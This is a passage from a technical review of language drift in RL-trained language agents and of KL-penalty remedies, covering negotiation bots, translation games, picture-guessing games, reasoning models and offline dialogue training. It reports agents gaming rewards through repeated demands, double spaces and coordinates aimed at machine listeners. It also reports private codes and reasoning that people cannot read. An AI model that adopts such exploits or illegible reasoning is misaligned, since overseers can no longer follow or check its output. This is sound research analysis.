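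With both remedies, the agent's English stayed largely intact. Its perplexity on human test messages (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, an increase in loss of about 0.07 nats per token. Lewis and colleagues note that some of this increase may reflect new bargaining decisions instead of worse language. They report no run with only one remedy, so it is unclear which mattered more.

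One drawback of a frozen partner is that the agent can learn habits that work only on that partner. Against the pretrained model, the tuned agent averaged 7.1 points to its opponent's 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.3, less than the pretrained model's 4.7, because only 67 per cent of its negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 77 per cent for the pretrained model. The agents trained or programmed to maximise points tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked well on the simulated partner but often made people walk away.

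The strongest agent, which also simulated possible continuations before each message, annoyed people in another way, by opening with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that these phrases usually came at the end of the human dialogues, so the model predicted that its partner would accept whatever followed them. The agent still wrote English sentences, but it no longer used "Deal" the way people do.

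### The "secret language" reports

In July 2017 the press reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots in alarm because they had invented a private language. The stories printed lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Facebook had already mentioned this language drift in passing in its June announcement, as the reason for freezing the second model.

Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes that "there was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." In some early experiments, the team had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal, not for good English. After thousands of conversations, the agents were using words in ways that people wouldn't. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped those experiments and changed the training. A Facebook spokesperson similarly explained in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*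 that the researchers had not set out to study an invented language.

Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, said there had been "no reward to sticking to English language". He compared the result to human shorthand, in which saying "the" five times might mean the speaker wants five copies of an item. According to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), he called the coverage "clickbaity" and pointed out that research on agents inventing languages goes back decades.

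The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked the panic but blamed the gibberish on a software bug, which doesn't match Lewis's account. The training worked as designed, but the objective had no term to keep the output in English.

### From French to German through English

Lee and colleagues designed a task that measures how much English agents lose, which the press samples and Lewis and colleagues' single sentence don't show. Agent A translates a French sentence into English, and Agent B translates A's English into German. The reward depends only on the German, but the dataset includes a correct English version of every sentence, so the researchers can also score the English.

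Both agents first learned to translate from transcripts of TED talks. Their joint training used about 30,000 image captions, each in all three languages. Agent A learned by REINFORCE with the reward

R = log p_B(German reference | English message)

which is high when B finds the correct German easy to predict from A's message. Agent B learned by maximum likelihood to produce the German from whatever A wrote. Agent A tended to repeat the same token on and on, so the researchers limited each message to the length of the French sentence.

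They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The trained systems' scores are averages over three runs. The language-model and image rewards are described below.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents, no joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only Agent B trained | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
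| Task + image reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Task + language model of Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Task + language model of Wikipedia + image reward | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Task + language model of captions (COCO) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Task + language model of captions (COCO) + image reward | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Joint training on the task reward raised the German score by 8.2 points and cut the English score by 14.8. Most of the German gain didn't require drift. With Agent A frozen, Agent B gained 6.1 points by adapting to captions and to A's English, and letting A change its English added another 2.1.

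The drifted messages were ungrammatical and repetitive. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, Agent A wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table" and repeated "table" several more times. Agent B still produced a German sentence about an older man in black looking at the table, but changed the jacket to a shirt.

Some words also changed meaning. In one run, Agent A began to write "punk" for "child", and Agent B correctly translated it as *Kind*, the German for "child". Agent A used "punk" in its messages for 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference contained "child". No training data linked the two words, so the agents must have developed this convention during joint training.

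### A language model in the reward

To keep the messages English, Lee and colleagues trained a separate language model on English text and added its score for the message to Agent A's reward:

R = log p_B(German reference | message) + β · log p_LM(message)

The added term is the log-prior part of a KL penalty with coefficient β. The other part of such a penalty is an entropy bonus, which the objective also includes, with its own weight, to encourage exploration. With suitable weights, the two terms would roughly add up to a KL penalty for diverging from the language model. The paper doesn't present them that way or cite Sequence Tutor, whose Q-learning variant also used a log-prior reward.

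The prior here is not the pretrained Agent A, however. It is a general model of English that never sees the French sentence. The difference matters because the log probability that a translator gives a message splits into two parts:

log p(message | French) = log p(message) + log [ p(message | French) / p(message) ]

The first part is high for ordinary English. The second is high when the French sentence makes the message more likely, that is, when the message fits what the French means. A language model's score measures only the first part. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sender that has to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" but instead writes that democracy is a political system. The language model would score this sentence well because it is good English.

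A language-model reward discourages strange words but can encourage a common word with the wrong meaning. Suppose the French word is *enfant*, and the language model gives "child" a probability of 0.01 at that position, "punk" 0.00001, and "man" 0.04 because captions mention men more often. Relative to "child", it penalises "punk" by 6.9 nats but favours "man" by 1.4. A translation model conditioned on the French might give "child" 0.9, "man" 0.0001 and "punk" 0.000001. Used as the prior instead, it would penalise "man" by 9.1 nats and "punk" by 13.7.

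Lee and colleagues measured how often Agent A reproduced a word of each type when the English reference contained it, and their results fit this explanation.

| Type of word | Task reward only | + language model | + language model and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Full stop | 36% | 84% | 88% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
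| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

The language model restored much of the grammar but barely helped with nouns and verbs, and the agent reproduced fewer adjectives than before. Its messages also overused frequent tokens, especially quotation marks, which are common in language model training text but rare in captions.

To restore the meaning, the researchers added a reward based on images. A separate model, trained to match pictures with captions, scored how well Agent A's message identified the picture that the French caption described. This reward doesn't require good grammar, and on its own it raised English BLEU only from 12.38 to 14.20. When the researchers combined it with the language model, BLEU reached 26.24 at best, and they found no cases like "punk" for "child".

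Some of the improvement may come from learning to write captions rather than from preventing drift. The pretrained Agent A had learned from talks, so its English score of 27.18 on captions could improve a lot. Language models trained on captions gave higher scores than the one trained on Wikipedia. A language model trained on Wikipedia and two sets of captions gave a score of 23.60, lower than models trained on either set of captions alone.

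Using a language model to keep Agent A's English natural also improved the German translations. Restricting what Agent A can write cannot raise the best achievable task reward, but Lee and colleagues suggest that it narrows the search to a more stable set of messages. Without the restriction, the agents had probably settled on a poor code, or on one that worked less well for new sentences.

The experiment did not test the frozen, pretrained Agent A as the prior. Because Agent A takes the French sentence as input, a KL penalty for diverging from the frozen copy would protect meaning as well as grammar without requiring images, though it would also preserve that copy's translation errors.

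### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues looked for a remedy that needs no images, no language model and no further use of the pretraining data. They adapted iterated learning, a theory of how human languages stay regular as each generation learns from the last. A learner who hears only limited examples picks up the general patterns more easily than the exceptions, so the exceptions tend to die out.

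Their method, seeded iterated learning, starts with a pretrained student and repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher, and train the teacher and its partner on the task for a while.
2. Have the teacher write messages for many training inputs.
3. Train the student briefly to imitate those messages.
4. Freeze the student and train its partner to understand it.

In the translation game, the teacher trained for 4,000 steps per cycle and the student imitated it for 200. The short imitation phase is meant to pass on what the teacher learned about the task without the odd wordings it picked up. Lu and colleagues replaced REINFORCE with a method that sends an approximate gradient from the German translator back through the words of the English message.

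They compared their method with training on the task alone and with training on the task plus a likelihood loss, weighted by α, on the original translation data. The last column shows how often an image-matching model, given the English message, picked the right picture out of 20.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained agents | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
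| Only the German translator trained | 29.39 | 22.02 | 21.9% |
| Task reward only | 14.5 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
| Task + likelihood loss, α = 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 13.6% |
| Task + likelihood loss, α = 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Task + likelihood loss, α = 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English score at its pretrained level. But the likelihood loss with α = 1 came within a point of it in German and did slightly better on both measures of English. Seeded iterated learning's main practical advantage is that it doesn't need the original translation data after pretraining, though the task reward still requires the German reference captions.

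The method has no fixed prior, since each student starts from the previous one. In KL control, a prior that moves with the policy lets small steps add up to a large departure from the original model. Here the imitation phase seems to counteract the drift in each cycle. In most cycles, a language model trained on captions gave the student's messages a higher probability than the messages of the teacher it had just imitated. When the researchers stopped the cycles partway and continued with the task reward alone, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept improving. When they instead restarted each student from the original pretrained model, the German score soon stopped rising.

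Twenty-two people compared pairs of English translations. When they could also see the French sentence, they preferred seeded iterated learning to task-only training in 88 per cent of cases and to the pretrained agent in 60 per cent. When they saw only the English, they preferred the pretrained agent to seeded iterated learning in 59 per cent. Neither comparison with the pretrained agent was statistically significant.

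The new method still produced some bad messages, such as "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue" for a man cooking burgers on a black grill. Lu and colleagues found that such failures were most common with rare words.

Lu and colleagues also tested a full KL penalty, with a language model of captions as the prior, and it did worse than the task reward alone in both languages. Without the penalty's entropy bonus, only a log-prior reward like Lee and colleagues' remained. This did better than the task reward alone in both languages, though the English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning. Lu and colleagues attribute the full penalty's poor results to the entropy bonus, which encourages exploration. Translation needs only one good message per sentence, so variety has little value and can make messages harder for the partner to read. But the prior was not conditioned on the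 French sentence, so the result is weak evidence against penalizing KL divergence from the pretrained sender itself, which other researchers tried in picture-guessing games.

### Reasoning models that write for themselves

A similar problem later appeared in language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a set layout. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but the reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

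R1-Zero writes its reasoning and then uses that text to produce the answer, so the same network is both writer and reader. The two roles change together, much as the two translation agents did. Training rewards any notation that helps the model reach the right answer.

DeepSeek used a loose KL penalty. The coefficient was 0.001, and the company replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how far the model moved between replacements, but it did not keep the model's language close to that of the original.

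For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then added a language-consistency reward:

r_language = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If 80 of 100 words are in the target language, the reward is 0.8. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics results were about the same with the reward, and coding results were slightly worse. Like Lee and colleagues' language model, this reward measures form and not meaning, so a nonsensical passage entirely in the target language would receive the full reward.

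Language mixing may be a mild case of drift. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, point out that bilingual people also mix languages, so mixing may not be drift. They also cite a 2025 study by Jose that found passages in leading models' reasoning that people could not understand. Performance dropped considerably without those passages, so the models were apparently using them.

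Sullivan and Koller define language drift as KL(human‖π), the divergence of the model from the distribution of human language, with the arguments in the opposite order from the KL penalty. They prove that a reward for final answers alone sets no upper limit on drift, because the reasoning can change in any way as long as the answers don't get worse. Supervised training on a fixed set of examples does set one.

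They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without harming performance. The theorem does not establish this, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose people would answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the model always writes exactly the reasoning they would, so the reasoning stays equally readable. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time, the drift in its answers is 0.14 nats. At 99.99 per cent it is 0.60 nats, and it grows without limit as the model's accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

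Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift could be in the answers. They reply that if a model writes reasoning that would lead a person to a wrong answer and then gives the right one, the meaning of that reasoning must have changed. This is a reasonable point about problems that people usually get wrong, but it doesn't show how much readability would be lost for a given gain in accuracy. In their experiments, reinforcement learning caused more drift than supervised training when the original model could not already solve the task. Separate runs from the same starting model also developed different language habits, which is expected if many codes earn the same reward.

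Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured how useful one model's reasoning is to another. They collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models, gave two weaker models progressively longer parts of each trace, and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the correct answer. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the weaker models less (a correlation of −0.39), and the length of the reasoning explained little of this relationship.

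The pattern has clear exceptions. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came second to last for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, came first. The study compares different models instead of following one through training, so it can't show that reinforcement learning made their reasoning less readable. A strong model may skip steps that a weaker one needs, while still writing ordinary English.

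## KL penalties in picture-guessing games

In a referential game, a speaker describes a target picture, and a listener tries to pick it out from among other pictures, called distractors. Both earn a reward if the listener picks correctly. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) credits the philosopher David Lewis with introducing these games in 1969. As in the translation game, any code that the speaker and listener share earns the full reward. But a person can easily take the listener's place, so researchers can measure how much of the code people understand.

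### A language prior for an invented code

*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) had two neural networks play the game with single symbols as messages. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) allowed strings of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. Its speaker saw one photograph, and its listener had to find that photograph among 127 others, so a random guess would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Both networks started from random weights and had to learn a shared code through training.

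Havrylov and Titov mainly trained the pair with an approximate gradient that passes from the listener back through the chosen words to the speaker. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates. To make the code more like a natural language, they added the term

KL( q(m|t) ‖ p(m) )

Here q(m|t) is the speaker's probability of message m for target picture t, and p(m) is the probability of m under a language model. The policy q is the first argument of the KL divergence and the prior p is the second, as in KL control. Havrylov and Titov explain that the term favours messages that are probable in natural language and keeps the speaker's entropy high. These two effects correspond to the two parts of the KL penalty. They estimated the penalty from one sampled message at a time.

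The language model, which served as the prior, was a recurrent network trained on the captions of half the training photographs, so it modeled the English used in captions. The speaker and listener were trained on the other half, and the speaker did not start as a copy of the language model.

For comparison, Havrylov and Titov trained a listener on photographs paired with human captions. The omission score in the last column is the largest drop in the target's probability when one word is removed from the message.

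| Messages | Listener correct | Updates | Omission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code, no KL term | 95.65% | 27,600 | 0.193 |
| Invented code with KL term | 52.51% | 11,600 | 0.258 |
| Human captions | 52.51% | 16,100 | 0.287 |

With the KL term, training took fewer than half as many updates, but the success rate fell by 43 percentage points. The higher omission score suggests that some words carried much of the information, as nouns and adjectives do in English. Without the term, the code spread information more evenly across its symbols, which Havrylov and Titov compare to letters or syllables.

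They take the equal success rates as a sign that the regularised code works about as well as natural language. The evidence for this is thin. The rates match to two decimal places on more than 40,000 test pictures, which is an odd coincidence, and the paper includes no sample messages from the regularised speaker or results with human listeners. In the reviews that NIPS (2017) published with the paper, one reviewer found it hard to conclude much from the experiment and suggested varying the strength of the penalty, but the published version still reports only one setting.

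Havrylov and Titov interpret their system as a variational autoencoder, in which one network encodes an input as a hidden variable and another reconstructs the input from it. The hidden variable is the message, and the language model is its prior. Their paper doesn't cite Jaques and colleagues or mention control theory.

They cite an earlier model of this kind, which Miao and Blunsom (2016), in *Language as a Latent Variable*, built to shorten sentences. One network compresses a sentence s into a shorter one, c, and another reconstructs s from c. The objective is

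E over c from q of [ log p(s|c) ] − λ · KL( q(c|s) ‖ p(c) )

where p(c) is a pretrained language model. This is the KL-penalised objective with successful reconstruction as the reward, and Miao and Blunsom trained the compressor with REINFORCE. They set λ to 0.1 because the language model preferred short sentences, which could leave too little information for the reconstruction. Their paper appeared in September 2016, two months before the Sequence Tutor preprint. Researchers thus arrived at a KL penalty towards a pretrained sequence model from variational inference as well as from control theory. Neither Miao and Blunsom's compressor nor Havrylov and Titov's speaker, however, was a pretrained generator that the penalty was meant to preserve.

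### Priors with and without the picture

Havrylov and Titov warn that their KL term does not preserve the meanings of words. The speaker could use "red" for blue things and still produce ordinary caption English, because the language model doesn't take the picture as input. Similarly, the language model in the translation game didn't take the French sentence as input.

Suppose half the pictures show a red ball and half a blue one, and the language model gives "red" and "blue" a probability of 0.5 each. A captioner, which takes the picture as input, gives the right word a probability of 0.95 and the wrong one 0.05. The table compares three speakers, each with a listener that has learned what that speaker's words mean.

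| Speaker | Listener correct | KL from language model | KL from captioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right word | 100% | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Swaps the two words | 100% | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Picks a word at random | 50% | 0 | 0.83 |

The language model gives the correct code and the swapped code the same penalty. It gives no penalty at all to the speaker whose messages are useless. This follows from an identity for the average penalty over all pictures:

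average KL( q(m|t) ‖ p(m) ) = I(m; t) + KL( q(m) ‖ p(m) )

Here q(m) is the distribution of the speaker's messages across all pictures, and I(m; t) is the mutual information, which measures how much a message reveals about its picture. The first term penalizes informative messages, and the second penalizes unnatural language. Picking one photograph out of 128 with certainty takes at least log 128, or 4.85 nats, of information, so the first term would be at least that large even for a speaker of flawless English. Part of the fall in success from 96 to 53 per cent may therefore come from this penalty rather than from the limits of English captions.

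Havrylov and Titov's own remedy was to train the speaker to write captions as well as play the game, using a quarter of the photographs for captioning and the rest for the game. Its captions scored almost as well as those of a speaker trained only on captioning, with a CIDEr of 0.590 compared with 0.594. Havrylov and Titov did not report how well the listener did.

### Fine-tuning a captioner for the game

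Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman at DeepMind started instead with a speaker that already wrote English (*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, 2020). They pretrained it to caption synthetic scenes featuring two characters, Mike and Jenny, and then trained it with REINFORCE to play the game. The listener chose between two pictures, and the speaker received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. Most experiments used a joint listener, which learned alongside the speaker.

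They feared that training on the reward would make the captioner lose the English it had learned, so they added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. They credit the penalty to Havrylov and Titov and don't cite Jaques and colleagues. They cite OpenAI's 2019 fine-tuning of GPT-2 only as an example of learning from human rewards. They describe the penalty as the divergence between the pretrained and fine-tuned models but don't specify its direction. The prior is now the pretrained speaker, as in Sequence Tutor, and it presumably takes the target picture as input, as the fine-tuned speaker does.

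The next table gives results for pairs of similar pictures, where random guessing succeeds half the time. Each figure for human listeners comes from 400 judgments. The last column is the average log probability of a message under a separate language model that doesn't take the picture as input.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Human listener | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner, no game training | 0.77 | 0.78 | −8.63 |
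| Reward only | 0.82 | 0.62 | −442.00 |
| Reward + KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.69 | −11.75 |
| Reward + likelihood loss, weight 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | −18.08 |
| Reward + likelihood loss, weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −10.68 |
| Random weights, reward only | 0.98 | 0.50 | not reported |

The untrained captioner's figures come from always taking the most probable word. Choosing the most probable of 20 sampled captions gave similar results, with a success rate of 0.77 among people.

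Without the penalty, the tuned captioner stopped producing coherent English. One message began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. With the penalty, the captioner described the same picture as "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but uses the wrong preposition. The large drop in log probability without the penalty is partly due to the length of the repetitive messages. If one ran to 25 tokens, the length of the longest caption in the data, −442 would be about −18 nats per token.

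The penalty clearly kept the speaker's output close to English, but its benefit for communication is smaller and less certain. With the penalty, human success rose from 0.62 to 0.69, a difference of about two standard errors, while success with the joint listener fell slightly. People still did better with the original captioner, at 0.78, than with the speaker trained on the game with the penalty. That comparison is a little less secure because people received the two speakers' messages in separate sessions. Still, there is no evidence in the experiment that training on the game helped any listener except the joint one.

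One reason is that the speaker had little room to improve. Lazaridou and colleagues still gave the captioner only one picture during fine-tuning, so it could not tailor its description to the distractor. People identified the target 81 per cent of the time from a random human-written caption, which was also chosen without regard to the distractor. Choosing the caption that shared the fewest words with the distractor's captions raised this to 87 per cent.

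### Reranking a frozen captioner

Lazaridou and colleagues' alternative freezes the captioner's weights. The captioner generates 20 candidate captions of the target, and a small added network, the reranker, takes both pictures as input and learns from the game's reward which caption to send.

They tried two designs. The product of experts chooses caption s with probability proportional to

f(s | both pictures) · p(s | target)^λ

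where f is the reranker's learned preference and p is the captioner's probability. At λ = 0, the captioner affects only which candidates are available. The noisy-channel version replaces f with the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to choose the target after reading s, and sets λ to 1. This has the same form as the optimal policy π* with the log of that estimate as the reward and β = 1. The captioner's preferences count twice, however, because it also supplies the candidates.

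| Speaker | Joint listener | Human listener | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of experts, λ = 0 | 0.92 | 0.81 | −10.18 |
| Product of experts, λ = 1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | −8.95 |
| Noisy channel | 0.83 | 0.86 | −10.02 |

The noisy-channel speaker was the only speaker to beat the captioner significantly with human listeners, and it nearly matched the rule that chose among human-written captions. Some of its lead over the KL-tuned speaker probably comes from extra input, since the rerankers could compare the target with the distractor and the KL-tuned speaker couldn't. The result therefore doesn't show that reranking is better than a KL penalty in general.

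Reranking limits departure from the prior more strictly than a KL penalty does. A caption can win only if it is among the 20 candidates, so its chance of winning is at most 20 times its probability in a single draw. The reranked speaker's KL divergence from the sampling distribution therefore cannot exceed log 20, or 3.00 nats, however large the reward, whereas a KL penalty sets no such limit.

The same limit is a weakness when good captions are rare. If a suitable caption has a probability of one in a thousand, 20 samples will include it only about 2 per cent of the time. Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to work poorly with a general model such as GPT-2, whose samples may not fit the situation at all.

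Concern about exploiting a neural listener predates the KL penalties in these games. Andreas and Klein (2016), in *Reasoning About Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, sampled descriptions from a speaker model, scored them with a listener model, and used a weight to balance the two models' scores. They worried that optimising against the listener directly could find sentences that produced the right response but "no longer bear any resemblance to human language use". *Colors in Context* (2017) describes their sampling step as a way of keeping the speaker's language human-like.

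### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a speaker's language can depart from people's:

- Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar, as in "camping camping". They measure it by a message's log probability under a language model.
- Semantic drift is a mismatch between the literal meaning of a message and the target picture. One reranked speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", using "tree" for the ground. They measure it by a message's log probability under a model that takes the picture as input, and by its overlap with human captions.
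- Pragmatic drift is a difference between how the speaker's partner interprets a message and how a person would. They estimate it by subtracting human success from the joint listener's success.

Structural and semantic drift here correspond to the syntactic and semantic drift that Lee and colleagues described in the translation game. The KL penalty reduced both. On the semantic measure, the log probability of a message given the picture was −279.55 without the penalty and −10.78 with it, compared with −7.72 for the original captioner. The share of a message's words, excluding function words, that also appeared in human captions rose from 0.33 without the penalty to 0.70 with it.

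Pragmatic drift can remain even if every message is fluent and true. To test this, Lazaridou and colleagues had a product-of-experts reranker choose among captions that people had written for the target. They then used the reward to train the networks that process the pictures as well.

| Parts trained on the reward | Joint listener | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Reranker and speaker's image network | 0.92 | 0.90 |
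| Reranker and both image networks | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Each time the networks were given more freedom to adapt to each other, the joint listener's success rose and people's success fell. Overall, the joint listener gained 8 points and people lost a modest 4, although every message was still a human caption of the right picture.

In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the joint listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the networks had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat, or to indicate the picture with darker pixels. One correct choice between two pictures could also be luck, so the accuracy figures are better evidence than this example.

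The gap in success rates between human and joint listeners is a rough measure of such codes, because people may interpret English better than the network does. With random human captions, people succeeded 81 per cent of the time and the joint listener 74 per cent. A private code can therefore exist even when the gap is zero or negative.

A KL penalty does little to prevent this kind of code. Suppose "Mike has a hat" and "Mike is outdoors" are both true of both pictures, and the captioner gives each sentence a probability of 0.5. The speaker sends the hat sentence when the target is the darker picture and the other sentence when it is the lighter one. Each message has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the captioner. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 0.07, while moving from guessing to always succeeding raises the average reward from 0 to 1. By contrast, a speaker that reliably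 produced a message with a log probability of −280 under the captioner would be penalized by about 28.

Raising the coefficient wouldn't distinguish the private code from good communication. If the hat sentence were true only of the target, a speaker that always chose it for that reason would also depart from the captioner by 0.69 nats. The penalty depends on how far the speaker's choices differ from the prior's, not on whether a person could follow the reason for them.

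### Training against a frozen listener

The codes arise because the speaker and listener adapt to each other, so Lazaridou and colleagues also trained speakers against a frozen listener. This listener had been trained to interpret human captions chosen to distinguish the target from the distractor. Human success with the KL-tuned speaker rose from 0.69 to 0.75, still slightly below the original captioner's 0.78. It also rose for the product-of-experts reranker with λ = 0, from 0.81 to 0.86, but fell from 0.71 to 0.68 for the speaker with the 0.1 likelihood loss. Lazaridou and colleagues reported no run with a frozen listener and reward alone, so the contribution of the KL penalty in this setting is unknown.

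Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, trained a captioner against a frozen listener without a KL term. The listener was CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, and the captioner had learned from descriptions attached to images on the web. People then tried to pick the target out of ten similar pictures. They succeeded 36.2 per cent of the time with the original captioner's captions, 47.6 per cent with the fine-tuned captioner's and 42.8 per cent with the human-written descriptions.

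Tuning made the captions much less like the web descriptions, with CIDEr falling from 87.22 to 55.26. This change helped people, because many web descriptions are vague out of context. For one picture, the original captioner reproduced the human description, "digital art selected for the #", while the tuned one mentioned a boy in a pond with a lot of stars. A strong KL penalty would have favoured the vague wording. The researchers did use a very low learning rate of 10⁻⁷, which may have restrained the captioner less directly.

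A frozen listener can also be exploited, and recent work still uses a KL penalty to guard against this. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to describe objects in photographs. One of their listeners predicts where a person would look as each word arrives, and one of their rewards favours only the words needed to bring that gaze to the target. They subtract a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.02, for departing from the starting model. When they trained a speaker with this reward but without the penalty, the reward rose late in training, but descriptions shrank to one or two tokens and performance on the test sets got worse.

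With the penalty in place, the gaze-trained speaker that helped people most raised their success rate from 75.2 to 80.0 per cent and cut the average description from 15.4 words to 9.5. But some speakers still learned tricks suited to a machine listener. One speaker trained with a non-gaze listener put double spaces in 53 per cent of its descriptions, although the starting model never did. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra tokens gave the listener more chances to find the object. Some of the spaces fell inside words, which disrupted the synthetic speech that people heard in the test. Another speaker occasionally sent only coordinates, which the machine listener could interpret but people could not.

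## Offline training of chatbots on recorded conversations, 2019

In the picture-guessing games, a neural listener could supply as many rewards as training required, but a chatbot meant to please people has to learn from people, who answer slowly and may teach it bad habits. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew a chatbot within a day because users had taught it to write abusive messages. Jaques and colleagues, most of them at MIT, therefore used offline reinforcement learning, in which the model learns only from recorded conversations and researchers can check it before the public talks to it.

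Jaques and colleagues described Way Off-Policy learning in June 2019. "Off-policy" means that the training data come from a different policy than the one being trained. The method applies Sequence Tutor's KL control to dialogue and uses the KL penalty for a second purpose besides keeping the output fluent. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) is a revised version of this work with new experiments.

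### Why Q-learning fails on a fixed set of data

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) found in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that algorithms closely related to Q-learning fail when they can't collect their own data, even though Q-learning's update rule accepts experience from any source. In one experiment with a simulated hopping robot, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but only one of them chose the actions that produced it. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent that learned from an expert's recorded movements soon preferred movements the expert never made.

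The trouble with offline training starts with a flaw that G-learning was meant to fix. Q-learning takes the maximum over its value estimates, so it tends to pick one that is too high. The network estimates a value for every action, including actions that nobody tried in that situation, for which the estimates are little more than guesses. The highest guess then inflates the estimate for the previous step.

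An agent that can act corrects an overestimate by trying the action, getting a lower reward than expected and lowering its estimate. Overestimation is even useful to such an agent, because it leads it to explore the actions it knows least about. An agent trained on a fixed dataset can't try the action, so the error stays and spreads to the estimates for earlier steps.

The overestimation grows with the number of actions. In the G-learning example, with ten equally good actions, the largest estimate was about 1.5 too high on average. With 20,000 actions, the size of the chatbots' vocabulary, it would be about 4 too high. The error also accumulates over steps. If every state has fresh errors of this size, the estimates end up too high by 4γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is 4 for the chatbots' γ of 0.5, but almost 400 for a γ of 0.99, a common choice when training agents to play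 video games.

The recorded data was enough to test very few of these estimates. The 2019 study had 14,232 exchanges between a user and a chatbot, fewer than the 20,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Each position in a recorded reply shows the result of choosing only one of those tokens, in a context that may never occur again.

### How the prior limits overestimation

Way Off-Policy uses the objective from Sequence Tutor, with the conversation so far as part of the state, a pretrained chatbot as the prior and a KL coefficient of 2. The log-prior term in the penalty counteracts the maximum's bias toward untested tokens. Suppose ten plausible tokens share 99 per cent of the prior's probability, and the other 19,990 share 1 per cent. Each plausible token has a log probability of about −2.3, and each of the others about −14.5. An implausible token can then have the highest value only if the network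 overestimates it by about 12 more than it overestimates the plausible ones. Errors of around 4 are no longer large enough to do this, so the maximum is in effect taken over ten tokens instead of 20,000.

Jaques and colleagues also trained a version with Ψ-learning, which replaces the maximum with the softened maximum used for the melodies. This reduces the bias further. If all 20,000 tokens are equally probable under the prior and equally good, the softened maximum overestimates their value by about 0.5 instead of 4.

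Jaques and colleagues had justified the penalty differently in their work on melodies. The prior preserved qualities that the music rules didn't measure, so a complete reward would have made the prior unnecessary. In offline training, the penalty is useful even if the reward is perfect, because the estimates of future reward contain errors. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2020), an intermediate version of the work, makes this argument in its abstract.

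The argument has a gap, however. An estimate is reliable when the recorded data contain similar choices, but the prior measures how probable a token is for a chatbot pretrained on other text. More than 40 different chatbots produced the recorded replies, and a token can be natural English yet absent from those replies. In that case, the prior does not protect against an unreliable estimate.

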